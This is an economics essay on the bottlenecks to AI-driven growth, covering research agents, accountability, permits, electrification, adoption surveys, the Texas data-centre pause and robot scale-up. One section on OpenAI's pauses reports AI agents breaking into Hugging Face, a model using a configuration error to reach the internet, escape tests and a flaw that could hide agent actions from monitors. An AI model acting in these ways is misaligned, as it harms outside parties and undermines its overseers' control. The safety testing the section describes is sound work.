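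The gap between how much software is written and how much is released is well established, but its cause is uncertain. Hiring more reviewers might increase releases if too little review is holding them back, but it would do little if nobody wants the applications.

### AI agents as researchers

AI still lacks some of the judgement that research requires. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's data have changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as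 conference reviewers would.

Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done almost all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one software bug. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

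The agents failed mainly in deciding what to pursue. Their first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas, but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they still judged the papers not good enough in their own reviews.

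AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later criticized, but listed the serious ones alongside minor ones. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Using such reviews better might improve the results considerably. But because both papers were bad, the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewers could recognize a good one.

If AI agents could not reliably tell which of their papers were good, checking would become the next problem. Suppose one paper in 50 was worth publishing and an expert needed two days to judge each. Finding a good one would take 100 working days on average, however quickly the agents wrote the papers.

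Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the work. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the result does not depend on a single model. The result may still become outdated quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn found that newer models were rapidly getting better at designing experiments, though on problems with a measurable goal. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

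### Answering for the result

Even reliable AI may need a person to take responsibility for its work. Garicano distinguishes AI that can complete a task alone from AI that always needs a human contribution, such as a judgement, a physical action or the acceptance of responsibility. If computing power is plentiful and every task needs a person, human time is the scarce input and all income goes to labour. Pay also becomes more equal, because expert knowledge adds little when very capable AI is free. If AI can work alone and there is more computing power than the tasks require, people with less knowledge than the AI provides lose their jobs, and most income goes to whoever owns the opportunities to use it.

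Garicano, like Charles Jones, cites radiology, where the AI system CheXNet had outperformed people on some tests by 2017. He attributes the continued demand for radiologists to legal liability and to the variety of real cases, on which software can fail even if it does well on a test. His explanation is plausible, but the high demand does not show how much each factor contributes. If software still fails on unusual cases, better AI could fix that and leave only liability as an obstacle.

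Responsibility limits output only if the responsible person has to spend substantial time on each case. Someone who needed one minute per signature could sign off on about 100,000 cases in a working year, but those signatures would provide little protection against mistakes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests received human approval without a written comment, both before and after the rise in AI use. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully, but the number of these approvals roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half.

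A supplier could instead accept liability for its AI and buy insurance. The insurer would need to know how often the AI fails and how much a failure costs, and this takes longest to learn for rare and very expensive mistakes. Where the law requires a human decision, several parties also have to agree to a change.

### Demand for human presence

In some services, the human is part of what customers pay for. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that spending will move toward such services as AI makes ordinary goods cheap. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its work, then reversed course and hired more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that hospitality and details such as handwritten notes on cups had encouraged customers to stay. The example is useful because machines can already make coffee, but it is one company's account of its own strategy.

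Imas bases his broader case on how spending changes as people grow richer. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three quarters of the historical shift between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and the rest to changes in relative prices. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

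He also thinks people value things partly because others cannot have them. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. A human-made print gained 44 percent in value when it was the only copy, while an AI-generated one gained only 21 percent. This shows that human origin can matter even when buyers receive a similar object. However, the demand for exclusive art may be a poor guide to the demand for human accountants.

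Imas thinks workers' share of total income may fall, but he expects services in which people value the human element to remain a substantial part of the economy.

A reply below the essay, evidently by the economist Philip Trammell, objects that new products could keep such spending small. Since the Dark Ages, richer people have probably spent more on human performers than poorer people have, and average incomes are now hundreds of times higher. Yet the share of spending on human performers is still close to zero, presumably because people have found many other things to buy.

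The objection weakens any forecast based on what rich people buy today. Suppose spending on human services rises by 1.3 percent for every 1 percent rise in income. If incomes grew tenfold and the range of products stayed the same, the share of spending on those services would double, for example from 5 to 10 percent. New films, games or forms of travel could easily cancel that increase. But performers are only a small part of the human services Imas means, which also include teaching, care and therapy.

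Imas notes that these wider categories employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. That number is weak evidence of how many customers specifically want a human, because most of these services have had no adequate machine alternative. A family may hire a carer because no robot can safely lift an elderly parent. If a robot could, the family would have to decide whether a person's company was worth the extra cost.

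## Permission, agreement and reorganisation

Coordination limits progress when several parties must agree to a change or all change how they work. A power line, for example, needs agreement from landowners, the utility, the grid operator and an environmental agency. More intelligence can improve the plan, but any of these parties can still delay it.

A project that needs ten independent approvals, each 90 percent likely, has about a 35 percent chance of getting all ten, the same as for the ten deliveries to a building site. But an applicant who is refused can often revise the plan and ask again.

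| Chance that each party agrees | All ten agree at the first attempt | All ten agree if the applicant may ask each party twice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

If each party is 90 percent likely to agree, a second attempt helps as much as raising the likelihood of agreement on the first attempt to 99 percent, but it takes longer. If each decision takes three months and the parties decide one after another, ten approvals take 30 months even if no party refuses. If all ten decide at the same time and the applicant reapplies after every refusal, the average wait is a little over five months.

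The result also depends on the approvals being independent. Ten officials who rely on the same safety study will tend to agree or refuse together. If they always decide the same way, and each is 90 percent likely to agree, the chance of getting all ten approvals is 90 percent. A determined opponent lowers the chance. If nine parties are each 90 percent likely to agree and the tenth only 20 percent, the project has an 8 percent chance, and paperwork good enough to make the other nine certain to agree could raise it only to 20 percent.

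### Why parties refuse

A farmer may oppose a power line because he doesn't know how loud it will be or whether it will interfere with his irrigation. AI can help most when the obstacle is a lack of information like this. It can estimate the noise, compare a hundred routes and answer the farmer's questions at any hour.

Conflicting interests are harder to overcome, because the farmer may fully understand the plan and still lose by it. If the line is worth $20 million and costs each of ten landowners $1 million, a deal exists that leaves everyone better off. But each landowner can block the whole line, and if each demands $3 million, the total of $30 million is more than the line is worth. AI can propose a fair price, but landowners can still refuse it.

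Even after the parties agree, someone else may still hold a legal veto, as when a regulator has to approve a drug that doctors and patients already want. Procedures also have fixed lengths. In November 2026, staff at the Texas utility regulator gave the public 39 days to comment on a draft contract for connecting large electricity users. AI can write a comment in a minute, but that doesn't shorten the comment period.

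Finally, a company can have all the information and permission it needs and still have to reorganise. This means retraining staff, replacing old software and renegotiating contracts while it continues to serve its customers.

Amodei argues that many things cannot be done without breaking laws or harming people, which an AI with good values would not want to do. Such an AI would have to persuade, pay or wait like anyone else. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) gives these institutional and legal constraints more weight than Amodei does. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about AI research: even if AI could replace human researchers at equal cost, slow diffusion or regulation could keep people in those jobs.

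### The electric factory

The classic example of slow reorganisation is the electrification of American factories. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1881 and 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. According to David (1990), their share took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent.

A steam-powered factory ran from a single engine. As History News Network describes, owners stacked the floors around it, and drive belts carried power to every machine at the same speed. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else, which gained them almost nothing. According to Buteau in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, this changed once each machine had its own small motor. Factories no longer needed overhead shafts, so owners could put up lighter,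 single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order in which materials passed through them.

David attributes much of the delay to old factories that still worked. An owner with a working steam plant had little reason to tear it down, so electrification advanced fastest in growing industries, which were putting up new buildings anyway. Productivity in American manufacturing grew much faster after the First World War. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute this to the new kind of factory, which needed less fixed capital and produced more per worker.

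Immigration also fell sharply after the war and wages rose, which gave owners another reason to save labour. Some economists have doubted that electrification and computing have much in common, though *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* presents further evidence for the comparison. The most obvious difference with AI is that a company can install new software without rebuilding its premises. But an insurer whose old claims process still works may put off replacing it for the same reason that owners of working steam plants put off replacing theirs.

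### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this idea into a model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A general-purpose technology such as electricity or AI pays off only after firms have invested in new procedures, skills and ways of organising work. Official statistics count the staff who do this as a cost but mostly ignore what they create, because a better procedure is not a product that anyone sells. Measured productivity therefore falls or stagnates at first and rises later, in a curve shaped like a J.

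A firm with 100 workers that makes 100 units a year might assign ten of them to redesigning its work. For two years it makes 90 units a year, and output per worker falls by 10 percent. The redesign then lets all 100 workers make 120 units a year. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 0.9 to 1.2 units per worker, although the firm is only a fifth more productive than at the start. The extra output in the first year after the redesign makes up for the 20 units lost.

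Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 percent higher than the official level if the statistics had counted the intangible investments connected with computers and software. They inferred the size of these investments partly from companies' stock market values. The method is reasonable, but the exact figure is uncertain because share prices also reflect market power and investors' enthusiasm.

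People can also use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing result, because a failed reorganisation looks the same as a successful one for the first two years. The theory would be more convincing if firms that reorganised early also benefited early, which surveys can partly check.

### What surveys of adoption measure

Three recent surveys have measured how far AI has spread among firms. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey surveyed people at all levels of their organisations. The US Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they use AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted with the help of central banks.

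| Survey | Answers from | Use AI | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May to June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Nearly 90% | 37% report some effect on profit |
| Census Bureau, August 2026 | American businesses | 22% | – |
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives | 69% | 89% report no effect on productivity |

The share of firms using AI differs so much between surveys because they cover different firms and use different questions. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026) reports that 36 percent of respondents to the McKinsey survey work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Most American businesses, by contrast, have fewer than 20 employees. None of these figures measures how much of a firm's work AI does.

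The McKinsey result that has attracted most attention is that 40 percent of large organisations are now scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share reporting any effect on profit (earnings before interest and taxes) stayed at 37 percent. The two figures cover different groups, since the 40 percent refers only to organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Among smaller ones, the share scaling agents stayed at 22 percent. If both years are weighted by this year's mix of respondents, the share for all organisations rose only from about 24 to 29 percent. An organisation also counts as scaling agents if it does so in a single department, and even in IT, the most common one, only 12 percent do. A change this small might not show up in profits yet.

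The question about profit also has a low threshold, so a company that gained 0.1 percent last year and 3 percent this year would answer yes both times. However, the share that attributes at least 5 percent of profit to AI and calls its effect significant has also stayed at about 6 percent. With around 1,500 answers, the survey could easily miss a change of two or three percentage points.

Nearly three quarters of this successful 6 percent have fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. The J-curve predicts this. But on these numbers, only about one in six organisations that redesigned their work belongs to the successful group, compared with one in fifty of those that did not. Redesign may take time to produce results, or it may often fail. Successful companies may also have more money and better managers, which would help them both reorganise and profit.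 Tara Balakrishnan of McKinsey concludes that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". That is plausible, but McKinsey sells advice on such changes, and a fifth of respondents say the running costs of AI have limited their use of it.

The Census figures are better for measuring speed because the same question goes to a broad range of businesses. The share using AI was 18 percent in December 2025, when firms expected it to reach 21 percent within six months. It was 22 percent about eight months later, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Half of American businesses will use AI in 2031 if the share keeps growing by 6 percentage points a year, or in 2029 if it keeps growing by 35 percent a year. Either would be much faster than electrification, but a business that uses a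 chatbot to write one advertisement counts the same as one that has automated its accounts.

Yotzov and colleagues have the best information on AI's effects because their respondents run the firms and the surveyors verified their identities. More than 90 percent reported no effect on employment over the past three years. Executives spent an average of 1.5 hours a week using AI, counting those who didn't use it at all. Over the next three years, they expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25 percent.

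Those expectations deserve some caution. In the 2025 McKinsey survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had. Executives may also be too pessimistic, since the latest answers date from January and AI has improved since then. Because both surveys cover existing firms, they can miss the effect of companies that do not exist yet.

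### The Texas pause on data centres

Governments can withdraw permission much faster than firms can reorganise. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of data centres seeking to connect to the state's main grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, immediately stopped approving the start-up of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. It also halted Batch Zero, its first joint study of large new users. On 21 September Abbott also stopped environmental permits for data centres.

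News reports in November that Texas had ended its freeze were only partly correct, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The environmental agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due on 10 December, and the utility regulator plans to discuss them a week later.

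The official aims are to protect the grid, water supplies and local communities. Developers have to disclose their owners, tax breaks, expected use of power and water, and plans to limit noise and traffic, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Part of the problem was a lack of information. In August ERCOT had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of which was for data centres, while demand on the Texas grid has never gone much above 90 gigawatts. The regulator's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

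Developers have good reason to file speculative requests, because a place in the queue is valuable and costs little. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), most large users had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July to enter Batch Zero. That is $50 million for a one-gigawatt site, or about 0.2% of the site's roughly $30 billion cost. AI could identify duplicate projects by comparing thousands of pages of disclosures, but a higher deposit might remove more duplicates.

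ERCOT has since sorted many of the requests, provisionally putting 204 projects (66 gigawatts) in its top category and 158 (128 gigawatts) in the next, and excluding 373 (302 gigawatts) from Batch Zero. The top category alone would add almost three quarters to the record demand. Better information would not settle the matter, because existing customers have an interest in who pays for that. The draft contract now open for comment would make large users pay the full cost of the equipment that connects them.

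At the depreciation rate used earlier for electricity delays, the chips in a finished one-gigawatt data centre would lose about $1.1 billion in value during nearly four months without grid power. Few projects are in that position. A developer whose transformer arrives in 2029 may lose nothing if approval comes four months late, because the project would have had to wait for the transformer anyway. Some projects can also move to the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid or generate their own power. The governor's order did not cause all of the delay, either. Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, reports that ERCOT had already planned several audits, and that the order changed their timing and added requirements.

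The pause may still have been worthwhile. More than 200 people died in the Texas winter storm and blackouts of February 2021, and connecting large users carelessly puts a grid's other customers at risk. Protecting the grid requires checking projects that are about to connect, but it is less clear why projects years from connecting had to stop too. The December reports should show whether the audit found anything that ERCOT's normal process would have missed.

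### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026, although no regulator had ordered it to. In July, AI agents in one of its security tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early signs that its next model, Astra, might have hacking abilities at the highest risk level in its safety rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. *Pacing our model development* adds that OpenAI's other research, training and customer services continued.

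In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In late September OpenAI also held back a finished update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

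In these cases OpenAI lacked assurance, meaning good evidence that a model would stay within its limits and that the safeguards would hold if it did not. AI supplied part of that evidence. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired before it resumed training. People might have needed much longer than 11 days to find them.

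However, a company's own agents cannot supply independent evidence. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and the safety group Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The release of GPT-6.2 Astra is also weak evidence that the earlier problem is solved, because OpenAI itself decided when the model was good enough.

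The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7 percent of a year, and neither covered all of the company's work. The new safeguards may slow work more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that monitored work needs roughly 20 percent more computing power, so the same chips can do about 17 percent less of it for as long as the rule applies. In August, many projects were also still waiting to move to more secure systems.

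These delays protected outsiders as well as OpenAI. A flaw that lets agents reach the internet could harm companies that never agreed to take part in a test, as happened to Hugging Face. OpenAI could also act relatively easily because it controlled both the training and the decision to resume it. Its pauses ended within weeks, while Texas, where several agencies and hundreds of developers are involved, was still waiting after almost four months. But a developer that grants its own permission also has a reason to resume early, especially when rivals continue.

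### Slow and fast diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They divide the process into the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, adoption by individual users, and diffusion, in which organisations and laws adapt. Better models directly speed up invention. Diffusion depends on how fast people and institutions can change, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite electrification as a precedent.

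Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate to its developer but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Hospitals that have seen such failures will reasonably want evidence from their own patients before they trust the next tool. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that people use AI little even where it is available. In American survey data from 2024, AI use made up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Those data are now old, but the 1.5 hours a week that Yotzov and colleagues found among executives is still about 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

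Competition could make AI spread faster than the habits of existing firms suggest. An industry can change without every firm changing, if the firms that use AI well take customers from the others. Suppose these firms start with 5 percent of a market and their share grows by 12 percent a year, the average rate at which electric motors spread through factories after 1900. They would need about 20 years to reach half of the market. At 50 percent a year, they would need less than six.

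New firms have no old processes to replace, like the growing industries that electrified first. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more, and at the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised programmers' output far more in new code than in old code. The McKinsey survey gives less support, since smaller organisations were no more likely to be scaling agents than a year before, though many of them are long-established. Competition is also weakest where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most delay. A new hospital, for example, needs licences, insurance and doctors' trust before it can take patients from an old one.

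AI might also speed up agreement by translating, drafting contracts and finding trades that neither side had noticed. This would help most when the parties misunderstand each other. When their interests conflict, both sides can use the same tools, so a developer may submit a better application but face many better objections. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. Each side gains by misstating what the deal is worth to it, however capable its negotiator. AI could get around this only if it could verify those valuations, for instance by inspecting both sides' accounts, and both sides would have to consent to that.

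Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strongest for medicine, electricity grids and other fields where a mistake harms people who had no say in the decision. It is weaker for software, advertising or translation, where a new company can start selling without permission and customers can leave a slow company within a month.

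## Whether intelligence can work around its bottlenecks

Amodei expects the other factors of production to constrain intelligence heavily at first, but he thinks intelligence "increasingly routes around" them later, although physical laws stay absolute. For example, a drug trial that needs a year of follow-up might later need only a month if researchers find a blood test that predicts the result. For Amodei, the open questions are how fast this happens and in what order.

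One reader of his essay objected that he puts too much weight on these limits. The reader argued that AI could give a single bottleneck many times more thought than civilization has ever given any topic, and could not see how anyone could be confident that no workaround exists. This is a fair objection to anyone who calls a limit permanent without a physical reason. But the possibility of a workaround doesn't justify expecting one by a particular date, and a project with five bottlenecks stays slow until somebody has dealt with all five.

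### Three ways round a shortage

People facing a shortage can use less of the scarce input, switch to a method that does not need it, or make more of it. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives figures for copper that show how much the results of these responses can differ.

Engineers can design motors with less copper wire, up to a limit, and can save more copper by switching to aluminium. An aluminium cable that carries the same current has 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one and half the weight, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Mining more copper means digging poorer ore. The average grade has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today, and halving the grade doubles the rock that a mine must process for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that if the economy grew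 tenfold, mines would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. Below a grade of roughly 0.1 percent, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. That barrier matters much less than it would if aluminium couldn't replace copper.

Using less copper or switching to aluminium weakens the premise that inputs substitute poorly for one another. Opening new mines weakens the premise that the other inputs grow slowly. If AI-directed robots build and run those mines, that also breaks the premise that AI does not supply the other inputs.

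Cheap AI could also bring old methods back. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* compares a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty workers with a 2017 mill that employs five but needs far more machinery for each tonne of steel. At today's wages, the modern mill is cheaper. Binder estimates that robots and computing power could eventually replace a worker for about 8 percent of today's wage. The old design would then be cheaper because it needs less capital.

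### Why substitution gets easier with time

When the price of electricity doubles, a factory owner can switch off some lights this week, but replacing the furnace takes years. Economists call the general rule the Le Chatelier principle, after a chemist who studied how systems in equilibrium respond to a disturbance. In Paul Samuelson's original version, demand for a good responds more to its own price in the long run than in the short run. Milgrom and Roberts (1996), in *The LeChatelier Principle*, extended the result to large price changes and to many problems outside demand theory. The intuition is that a firm with more time can do everything it could have done at once, and also has other options.

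An elasticity of substitution (σ) measured over a short period can therefore be much too low. Suppose the price of intelligence halves relative to that of machines. Existing machines can use only a fixed amount of intelligence, while new designs use twice as much, which corresponds to a σ of 1. Each year firms replace 5 percent of their remaining old machines.

| Years after the price falls | Machines of the new design | Intelligence used per machine | σ that an economist would measure |
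|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.05 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.40 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 79% | 1.79 | 0.84 |
| No limit | 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

An economist with one year of data would take these inputs for near-perfect complements.

Energy followed a similar pattern. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, found that other inputs could hardly replace energy in the American economy in the short run. But energy-saving innovation rose sharply after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and they infer that considerable substitution is possible in the long run.

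A higher σ can raise a ceiling a great deal without removing it. In the two-input economy with equal weights, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the ceiling from 2 to 16 times the physical input. The principle gives no reason to expect σ to reach 1 in the long run. A critic also can't simply put a higher σ into every model. Jones and Tonetti already count automation separately, so raising σ between tasks in their model could count the same adjustment twice.

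The estimates of σ come from small wage changes, but Binder applies it to a fall of more than 90 percent in the cost of labour. He notes that this is far outside the range of those changes. His result could therefore be too high or too low.

How long the long run takes to arrive depends on what causes the delay. If engineers need ten years to invent a furnace that uses less power, AI might do it in one. But if owners keep old furnaces because they still work, as the owners of steam-powered factories did with their equipment, a better design helps only when the savings justify scrapping the old furnace.

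### Machines that build machines

The most ambitious way to overcome a shortage of machines is to have AI and robots build them. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide this process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and factories, doubling in number about once a year with present technology. Eventually, molecule-sized machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

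The argument depends mostly on the robot factories. The evidence is weakest for the last stage, which relies on analogies with living cells and on the past fall in manufacturing costs. The tenfold gain from directing people is also doubtful, because AI did not clearly help laboratory beginners complete the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

A stock grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 years if it doubles every year, and in about 20 years if it doubles every three years.

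If the physical input can grow like this, a low σ matters far less, because the ceiling on output rises as fast as the physical input grows. In the earlier example with a σ of 0.5 and intelligence doubling every year, output reached only 2.68 after ten years because the physical input grew slowly. Output reaches 62 if the physical input doubles every two years, and 1,024 if it doubles every year.

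*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, by the economist Robin Hanson, is an early model of such an economy. In the model, computer prices halve every two years, and machines that can do any job cut the doubling time of the world economy from 16 years to 18 months. If some jobs remain human-only, the doubling time is 27 months. Hanson's production function has a σ of 1, so human-only jobs keep a constant share of the economy. With a lower σ, their share would rise and slow growth further. Hanson also assumes that factories produce new machines instantly and that machines never wear out.

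Binder drops both of those assumptions. He starts from American government tables that record what about 400 industries buy from one another, to which he adds the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can reproduce itself:

$$x = A\,x + D\,x + g\,K\,x$$

Here x lists the output of each industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials and services needed, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K the equipment in use. The output left after materials and replacements becomes new equipment, and g is the highest growth rate that every industry can sustain together. If the economy has a single industry that needs $0.50 of materials, $0.10 of replacements and $0.60 of equipment per dollar of yearly output, g is 0.67 a year and the economy doubles in about 12 months.

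For the real tables, with robots and chips in place of workers, Binder also gets a doubling time of roughly a year. Costlier ores, cleaner energy and construction delays bring it to 1.2 years if factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency. In one of his examples, where people consume part of the output, it is about 2.2 years. Choosing better methods, such as the older steel mill, could shorten the initial one-year figure to between four and eight months.

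The result depends on robots that can do essentially all physical work in production. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that hardware has not been the obstacle. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through machines, so a machine under competent control can do skilled work. These examples support the view that robots mainly lack intelligence, though the machines involved do a narrow range of jobs, often slowly.

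Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Epoch AI reports that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but even at a fifth of human speed, the robot would pay for itself in about seven months. The main problem, according to Epoch AI, is that most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting, and few show it coping with new objects and places. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that suppliers could support production of hundreds of thousands of humanoids, but that a capable, efficient and safe one does not yet exist.

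### Building the first generation

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already consists mostly of factories making machinery, metals and energy, whereas today's economy makes mainly consumer goods and services. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder calculates the fastest transition between the two that keeps present living standards intact. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small, while energy takes longest. If half of output goes into investment and new equipment takes six months to build, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

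Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would afterwards double every 20 months. On those figures, a hundredfold increase takes about 14 years instead of 6.6, counted from when AI can do all the work. This is still far faster than any economy has ever grown, and if the robots work, the delay is much too short to make a forecast of 2 or 3 percent growth correct.

Shortages of individual parts could delay the start of a robot scale-up. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times present output. If humanoid production doubled about every three years, as robot production as a whole does, it would take some 15 years to reach that limit, which will have risen by then. If it doubled every year, it would reach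 the limit in five years, and suppliers would have to start work on new gearbox factories well before that.

Chips are harder to work around. Readers of Binder's series suggested that advanced chip production would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, and that chipmakers can compensate for long lead times by building more. He conceded that he had not investigated this in detail and that a larger sector in his tables could hide a bottleneck. Chips' small share of cost shows that companies could afford them, but not that they could build the factories in time. If demand doubles every year and a new factory takes four years to reach full output, companies need 15 times their existing capacity under construction at any moment. They would also need a similar surge in the specialized machines for those factories.

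Binder gives a simple formula for what delay does to growth. If r is the growth rate without delay and every new machine takes τ years to start work, the actual rate g satisfies

$$g = r\,e^{-g\tau}$$

| Delay before equipment works | Doubling time if r = 0.8 | Doubling time if r = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years | 0.4 years |
| 6 months | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 1 year | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
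| 2 years | 1.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 4 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |

A four-year delay on everything, which is as long as chip factories take now, still allows a doubling every 2.6 years. But delay removes much of the benefit of better machines. Equipment that is twice as productive halves the doubling time without delay, but cuts it by only about a quarter with a four-year delay. The delays in Binder's later calculations are also close to a technical minimum. He leaves out queues for turbines and transformers, removes all regulatory delays and assumes the fastest construction anyone has demonstrated, which leaves delays such as the time concrete needs to harden.

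### Energy, land and people

Energy and land limit how far the growth can go more than whether it can start. Binder estimates that building a fourfold larger economy with present methods would largely exhaust the world's oil. Switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Solar panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight would have to cover almost 4 percent of the planet's land to supply ten times as much, and more than a third to supply a hundred times as much. If nuclear reactors supplied that hundredfold increase instead, their heat alone would warm the Earth about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. More efficient machines would postpone these limits, as would panels at sea or in space, but an economy on Earth that doubles its energy use every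 year or two would reach them within a couple of decades.

Another reader of Amodei's essay went much further, expecting energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI surpassed top experts in 2027 and humanity went as fast as possible. Humanity would then produce about a million times as much power as reaches the Earth in sunlight. Getting there would take 33 doublings in eight years, or one every three months. Binder's fastest estimate for known production methods is one doubling every four months, once the transition is over.

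Tasks that only people can do may limit growth sooner than land does. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because workers displaced from the other tasks can move to the remaining ones. If production doubles every year, that takes 4.3 years, or less if the remaining tasks require skills that displaced workers lack. Binder expects that AI will have taken over the last tasks by then. If it has not, growth would be slow, as in the Jones and Tonetti paths where people always keep about 3 percent of tasks.

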